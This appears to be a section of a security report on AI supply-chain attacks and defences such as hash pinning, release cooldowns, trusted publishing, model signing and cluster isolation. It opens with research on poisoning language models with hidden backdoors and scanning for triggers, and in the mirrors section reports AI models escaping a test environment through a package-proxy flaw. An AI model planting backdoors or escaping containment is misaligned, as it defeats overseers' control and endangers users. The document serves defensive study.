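In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a poisoning attack during fine-tuning that hides its message in otherwise ordinary answers. The attack still worked after another model rewrote every example, and it also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Even a defender who knows how the attacker made the data may therefore be unable to filter it out.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), of Microsoft, had more success by examining the finished model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes their scanner, which relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise their malicious examples. It extracts fragments of what a model memorised, then tests which ones act as triggers. The defender needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. The method works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, so a subtler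 change, such as occasional insecure code, would be harder to find.

### Has anyone altered a production model this way?

No production model is publicly known to have had its weights or training data altered through a compromised framework or model hub. The closest case is the sabotage at ByteDance, but an intern carried it out from inside the company, and ByteDance said it affected a research project and not its commercial products. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face found no tampering with public models.

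The lack of known cases is good evidence that attackers have not been damaging models crudely and often, because users would notice models that failed or produced nonsense. It is much weaker evidence against changes that take effect only on a rare trigger, because few companies could detect one, and those that did might not publish it. The March thieves also collected cloud keys from hundreds of organisations, and some of those keys probably allowed changes to stored data or models.

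The attackers' motives give a better reason to think that models were not altered. Most of the groups in the documented cases wanted money, which they could get by mining cryptocurrency, selling credentials or extorting victims. Altering a model takes more skill, and the altered model has no obvious buyer. A government or a competitor, however, might have a reason to alter a model and would try to keep the change secret.

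## Which defences would have stopped these attacks

Most victims of the Ultralytics, Lightning and LiteLLM attacks would have been safe if they had either installed only files whose hashes they had already recorded or waited three days before adopting a new release. Neither defence would have helped the owners of open Ray clusters or kept the July intruder out of Hugging Face. A defence works only against attackers who need the step it blocks.

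### Packages

#### Pinning by hash

Pinning prevents an installer from installing a new file that nobody has chosen to accept. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. PyPI warns in its incident report on the March attacks that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so its output is not a lock file.

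Without version pinning, a dependency can become malicious after someone has reviewed the code that uses it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in January 2026, in which a harmless script named a dependency but no version. An attacker could later publish a malicious version, and the script would install it on its next run. No reviewer could have caught this because the malicious version did not yet exist. Pinning the dependency to a specific version would have prevented this with almost no effort from the script's author.

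Many users still don't pin their dependencies. PyPI reports that the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours 32 minutes in March and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI runs the index, so its figure for the exposure time deserves more weight than the earlier estimates of 40 to 46 minutes. The malicious downloads averaged about 780 a minute, against a normal rate of roughly 1,700 a minute for all versions. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took the latest version.

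Pinning is less common in build pipelines. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) found that only 4% of organisations using GitHub Actions pinned every third-party action by hash, and 71% pinned none. The attack that altered Trivy's tags worked because so many pipelines referred to Trivy by tag instead of by hash.

A lock file made during an attack records the malicious file as the correct one. An old lock file also keeps old flaws installed, as it did for anyone who stayed on the last clean LiteLLM version before March.

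#### Waiting before adopting a release

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age, which gives others time to find and remove a malicious one. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites developer William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. Most of the attacks on AI packages were much shorter. Lightning's malicious versions lasted 42 minutes and LiteLLM's October release under two hours. The torchtriton package stayed up for about five days, so a three-day wait would have protected only some of its victims.

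Automated updates make the first few hours after a release dangerous. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a malicious release of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, added it to a public project within five minutes. Datadog found that half of organisations used at least one library version within a day of its release.

Python's main installers now support waiting periods. uv added a rolling one in December 2025, pip added one in version 26.1 in 2026, and Poetry has one too. Dependabot now waits three days unless a project opts out. Conda, a package manager popular with scientists, still had no such setting, although its compatible rival Mamba added one in August 2026.

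Waiting before installing new releases would not have protected pipelines that used Trivy's altered tags, because the version they requested was already old. Waiting also does not help against accidental flaws. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* points out that these can outlast any waiting period.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait to install a new release rely on others to install it first and discover any attack. The March attack on LiteLLM supports this objection. Researchers noticed it because the malware crashed their machine, which would not have happened if everyone had waited. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that better-written malware would have gone unnoticed.

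But automated scanning detected Lightning's malicious releases after about 18 minutes, and scanners can check new releases while users wait. PyPI (2025) reports that it dealt with 66% of that year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. Those times start when somebody reports the malware, so they don't show how long an attack could go unnoticed. Waiting therefore protects well against attacks that scanners or other users notice quickly, but much less well against a patient attacker.

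#### What a delay costs

Cooldowns also delay security fixes. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* points out that a timer cannot distinguish an urgent fix from a malicious release. The point is fair, although Sonatype sells a filtering service as an alternative. Dependabot and its competitor Renovate therefore exempt security updates by default. Someone installing packages by hand has to override the cooldown.

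The exemption helps only if somebody has labelled the update as a security fix. The public record of the Transformers settings flaw appeared long after the fix, so an update tool that relied on such records would have treated that release as routine and delayed it, though only by a few days. Rushing to install a fix can also help an attacker, as when Ultralytics published a "fix" that contained the same malware as the version it replaced.

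A short wait adds little to the delay most companies already have. Datadog found that the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version, up from 215 a year earlier. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) distinguishes such neglect from a deliberate, limited wait, and cites earlier research linking outdated dependencies to security risk.

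Research teams may lose more from a week's wait, because a new model may need a library version released the same day and be unusable until the wait ends. uv lets users exempt individual packages from the wait, which is a reasonable compromise if the team tries the new release on a machine without valuable credentials.

#### Short-lived publishing credentials

Pinning and waiting protect users after an attacker has published a malicious release, while trusted publishing, which PyPI offers to maintainers, makes it harder for the attacker to publish one. The maintainers register with PyPI the repository and workflow that may release their package. When that workflow runs, the build service confirms its identity to PyPI, which issues a short-lived credential. The project therefore has no permanent publishing token that an attacker could steal and use weeks later.

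More than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025. It accounted for more than 20% of the files uploaded that year, but most uploads still used other methods.

Trusted publishing would probably have blocked the Lightning attack if the attacker used a stored token, as Snyk suspects. It could also have prevented the March attack on LiteLLM, but only if LiteLLM had kept Trivy out of the job that was allowed to publish, because a malicious scanner in that job could have requested a fresh credential. LiteLLM would also have had to move from CircleCI, which was not on PyPI's list of supported build services. LiteLLM has since adopted trusted publishing.

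Projects that adopt trusted publishing also need to revoke their old tokens. Ultralytics had adopted it, but the attacker used a leftover token for the last two malicious releases. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker controlled the pipeline itself, so a short-lived credential would not have helped.

#### Signed build records

A signed build record, which PyPI calls an attestation, links a package file to the workflow that published it. More detailed records follow the SLSA framework and, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), can include the build instructions, the build settings and the hashes of the dependencies. A user who knows which project should have built a package can reject a file from anywhere else.

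Maintainers have to do little to produce these records. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) says that most projects already using trusted publishing would not have to change anything. Yet only 17% of uploads to PyPI in 2025 included one. An installer that required a record would have rejected the other 83%, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

Attestation records have been more useful to investigators than to people installing packages. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, credits them with helping responders audit the Ultralytics attack. But they do not show how a file reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a file uploaded to two indexes has the same signature on both, so a valid signature cannot show that the file came from the intended index.

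### Models

#### Private copies of reviewed versions

An organisation can keep its own store of packages and models, called a private mirror, and allow its clusters to download only from there. Someone reviews a model at one exact commit and copies that version into the mirror. If a stranger later takes over the model's name, or its owner changes or deletes it, the cluster is unaffected. The identity company Okta recommends a similar arrangement for packages, with automatic scanning before developers can download an update.

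The benefit comes from reviewing releases before storing them. Many companies run a proxy that downloads whatever anyone requests and keeps a copy for next time. This saves bandwidth, but without a review, the proxy stores malicious releases too.

A mirror can also save time. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured how long a Kubernetes cluster takes to start serving a 140 GB model. Downloading the model again from ordinary cloud storage took 40.7 minutes, while starting from a container image already stored on the machine took 11.7 seconds. The first download of the image took about twice as long as an ordinary download, so this method saves time when a machine loads the same model repeatedly.

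But a mirror or proxy is another server to defend, and usually one that every machine can reach. In July 2026, according to Elastic, OpenAI's models got from their test environment onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal package proxy, which was meant to let isolated machines install software. A proxy's owner should therefore treat it as an exposed system, limit which outside addresses it can contact and keep unrelated credentials off it.

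#### Safe formats and isolated loading

Safetensors prevents attackers from hiding code in a weight file. It would have stopped the attacks that relied on malicious pickles, but not the fake privacy filter, whose malware was in a script, or the Transformers flaw, which could be exploited through a settings file.

Loading an unfamiliar model in an isolated process protects against more of these attacks because it limits what malicious code can reach, whatever file the code came from. The process should have no credentials, no network access and no write access to shared storage. Hugging Face's dataset worker, by contrast, had AWS keys and a database password while it read untrusted files.

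Isolation is practical for inspecting or converting a model, but harder to maintain for a model in daily use, which may need a GPU, a network connection and access to company data.

#### How model signing works

A model signature lets a user check that a model's files are the ones a particular publisher released. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main standard, which comes from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

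The signing tool hashes each file in the model's folder and puts the hashes in a list. The files can include the weights, settings, tokenizer and datasets. The signature covers the whole list, so changing any file makes the check fail. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

The publisher can sign with its own key, a company certificate, or Sigstore, a free service that removes the need for a permanent key. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account or build pipeline, gets a short-lived certificate, and signs. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.

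To verify a signed model, the user gives the verification tool the model, its signature and the identity of the expected signer. The tool recomputes the model's hashes, compares them with the signed list and checks that the expected signer signed it. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, tells users of its Granite models to require a specific IBM email address and the service that vouches for it.

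The user has to get that identity from a reliable source. Someone who copied it from a fake model's page would only confirm that the attacker had signed the files.

Checking the hashes adds little time if the software does it during the download. Kliukovkin found that this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time of a 140 GB model, while a separate check afterwards added 53%, because the machine had to read the whole file again. Publishers have more work, because they must sign a model again every time they fine-tune or compress it (*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, 2025).

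NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but Kliukovkin reports that checking signatures when a cluster downloads a model is still manual. He has proposed an automatic check for KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes. A model without a signature would not start, because an attacker who can replace a model can also delete its signature. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal.

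#### What a valid signature does not prove

A signature identifies the signer, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. If an intruder has poisoned the training data or taken over the build pipeline, the publisher signs the altered model. Among packages, LiteLLM's October release is the clearest example of this problem.

A genuine signature may also belong to the wrong model or version. Kliukovkin describes how an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older signed model with a known weakness, or a different model from the same publisher. The user therefore also has to check the model's name and version.

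Publishers may leave important files unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through templates and settings outside the signed files. Signing the whole release and checking the signature before use blocks this attack, but according to the paper, publishers often sign only part of a release, such as the weights. A signature that covered the tokenizer would also reveal the single-entry changes that HiddenLayer demonstrated.

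Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the signed files. The copy's weights have been rounded to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could confirm that such a copy came from the original. They examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, the usual format for these copies. None recorded enough about how the file was made for someone else to repeat the process and compare the results.

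The copies may still be benign and reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all from one publisher. Using only the information on the model pages, they could reproduce one. They matched seven of the eight exactly on ordinary Intel-type processors after supplying two missing details: the number format used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that slightly changes how the processor rounds numbers. Publishers could easily disclose both.

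The maker of a quantized copy could sign it, but the signature would only identify the maker, and a dishonest maker could sign an altered copy. Liu and Tsai also found that a targeted change could escape statistical checks for tampering, so only an exact rebuild gives firm evidence that the copy is unaltered.

### Clusters

Defences inside the cluster assume that something malicious will eventually run there, and try to limit what it can do.

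Authentication on internal services would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns at their first request. It also makes lateral movement harder, as long as the authentication token isn't readable on every machine.

Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions limit what a thief gains. Okta notes that the damage from the LiteLLM attack depended on whether victims revoked their stolen tokens in time and whether those tokens worked from the attacker's machine. It recommends tying each token to a private key held by the program that uses it, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere. Okta sells a system that does this. Malware still running on the victim's machine could use the token there, but the owner would then have one machine to clean rather than a stolen token that works from other machines.

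Blocking a pod's access to the metadata service prevents the pod from obtaining its host machine's permissions. The block has to be in the network. Hugging Face's dataset loader refused requests to the service, but that refusal couldn't stop the agent once it could run its own code in the pod.

Restricting outbound traffic makes it harder for attackers to send out stolen data or fetch more malware. Allowing only approved destinations works better than blocking known bad ones, since the Hugging Face agent used ordinary public websites. Attackers can still misuse approved sites. The Lightning and LiteLLM malware could both upload stolen data to GitHub, which many training jobs need to reach.

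### The main incidents compared

The table's results apply to a three-day waiting period and to lock files that users made before the attack. All the incidents were real attacks except the model-name takeover, which was a demonstration.

| Incident | Would have stopped it | Would have limited it | Would have made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Hash pinning: the outsider's file had a different hash. A private mirror as the only source: pip would not have checked PyPI | Waiting period: the package stayed up for about five days | Web filtering: the data left through DNS |
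| Ultralytics, 2024 | Hash pinning: the files were new. Waiting period: the first version lasted about 12 hours | Revoking old tokens or requiring build records: either would have blocked only the last two releases | Reading the source code: the malware entered through the build cache |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Hash pinning: LiteLLM could have pinned Trivy, and users could have pinned LiteLLM. Waiting period for users: PyPI blocked the files the same day | Narrow credentials: the malware could have reached fewer systems | A security scanner in the pipeline: it was the way in |
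| Lightning, April 2026 | Hash pinning or a waiting period: the releases lasted 42 minutes | Narrow credentials: the malware used stolen keys to open secret stores | Installing in a sandbox: the malware ran on import |
| Fake privacy filter, 2026 | Private mirror: the new upload would not have been on it | Isolated machine: it would have held no passwords to steal | Safetensors: the malware was in a script |
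| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No single defence here: the agent had several routes | Isolated loading, narrow credentials and blocked metadata access: each would have removed a step | Package pinning and safetensors: the agent used dataset files and settings |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Hash pinning or a waiting period: the package and images were gone within three hours | Narrow credentials: the attacker tried stolen AWS keys within hours | Short-lived publishing credentials and signatures: the real pipeline published the malware |
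| ShadowRay, 2023–2025 | Authentication: the attackers had only the clusters' addresses | Restricted outbound traffic: the miners had to reach outside servers | Hash pinning and signatures: the attackers submitted ordinary jobs |
| PoeLLM, 2026 | Prompt updates: a fix existed before the main scanning began | Restricted outbound traffic: infected servers could not have attacked others | Hash pinning: it would have kept the flawed version |
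| Model-name takeover, 2025 | Pinning the model to a commit: the stranger's repository did not contain it | Narrow permissions: the malicious model could have reached less | Package pinning: no package changed |

Pinning dependency versions and waiting before installing new releases work best against hijacked packages, and both are free. Neither protects a publicly reachable server, which needs authentication and prompt updates. Credentials with narrow permissions rarely stop an attack, but they would have reduced the damage in most of these cases, including those where the attacker got in by an unexpected route.

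The March attack on LiteLLM is a reason to treat security tools like any other outside software. If LiteLLM had run Trivy in a separate environment without secrets, the malicious version would have had much less to steal.

### Official guidance and law

PyPI gives the most specific official advice for Python users. In its report on the March attacks, it recommends lock files with hashes, and a waiting period combined with a separate check for urgent security fixes. It advises maintainers to avoid workflows that outsiders can trigger, pin the tools in their pipelines by commit, use trusted publishing, and protect every development account with two-factor authentication, preferably with a hardware key.

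PyPI also suggests requiring a person to approve each release through GitHub. This would stop an intruder who could start the release workflow but not approve the release. But a thief with a permanent PyPI token could skip the workflow and upload directly, and the October attacker at LiteLLM had a second engineer's token with which to approve the release.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets general security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU, but it doesn't prescribe hash pinning, waiting periods or model signing. It requires manufacturers to take care when they use other people's components, including open-source ones, and to sell products with secure default settings. As adopted, it requires them to report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours, and most of its other duties start on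 11 December 2027. A laboratory that uses a cluster only for its own research isn't selling a product, so the Act may not apply to that cluster.

CISA's deadlines for fixing exploited flaws, such as the three days it allowed for Ray, bind US federal agencies but not private companies.

### Who should do the checking

One view is that hubs and software developers should make the safe option the default, because most users will never choose it themselves. The evidence for this is strong. Most organisations don't pin their pipeline tools, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the common ways public code loads flagged models include no provenance checks. They argue for safer defaults in the loading libraries, which apply when a developer doesn't specify a setting.

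Changes to a package registry's defaults also apply to everyone at once. PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the start of 2024. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now also rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which protects users without any action on their part. Before the file rule, someone with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old release that users had pinned only by version number.

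The other view is that users must verify what they run, because a hub has no way to check what they meant to install. A hub can confirm that OpenAI signed a model, but it can't detect that a user who downloaded a lookalike wanted OpenAI's. Hubs also have limited staff. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has one full-time safety employee, supported by volunteers and outside researchers, while people create between 8,000 and 24,000 new projects a month. Hubs that blocked every suspicious file would also block many harmless ones, because scanners are often wrong.

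Hubs are better placed to enforce rules that don't depend on knowing the user's intentions, such as short-lived publishing credentials, limits on changing old releases and clear warnings about files that can run code. Developers of installers and loading libraries can likewise turn on waiting periods and safe loading. Users have to choose the publisher and version themselves. They also have to decide which credentials a training job can reach, which no hub could have done for the companies that ran LiteLLM.
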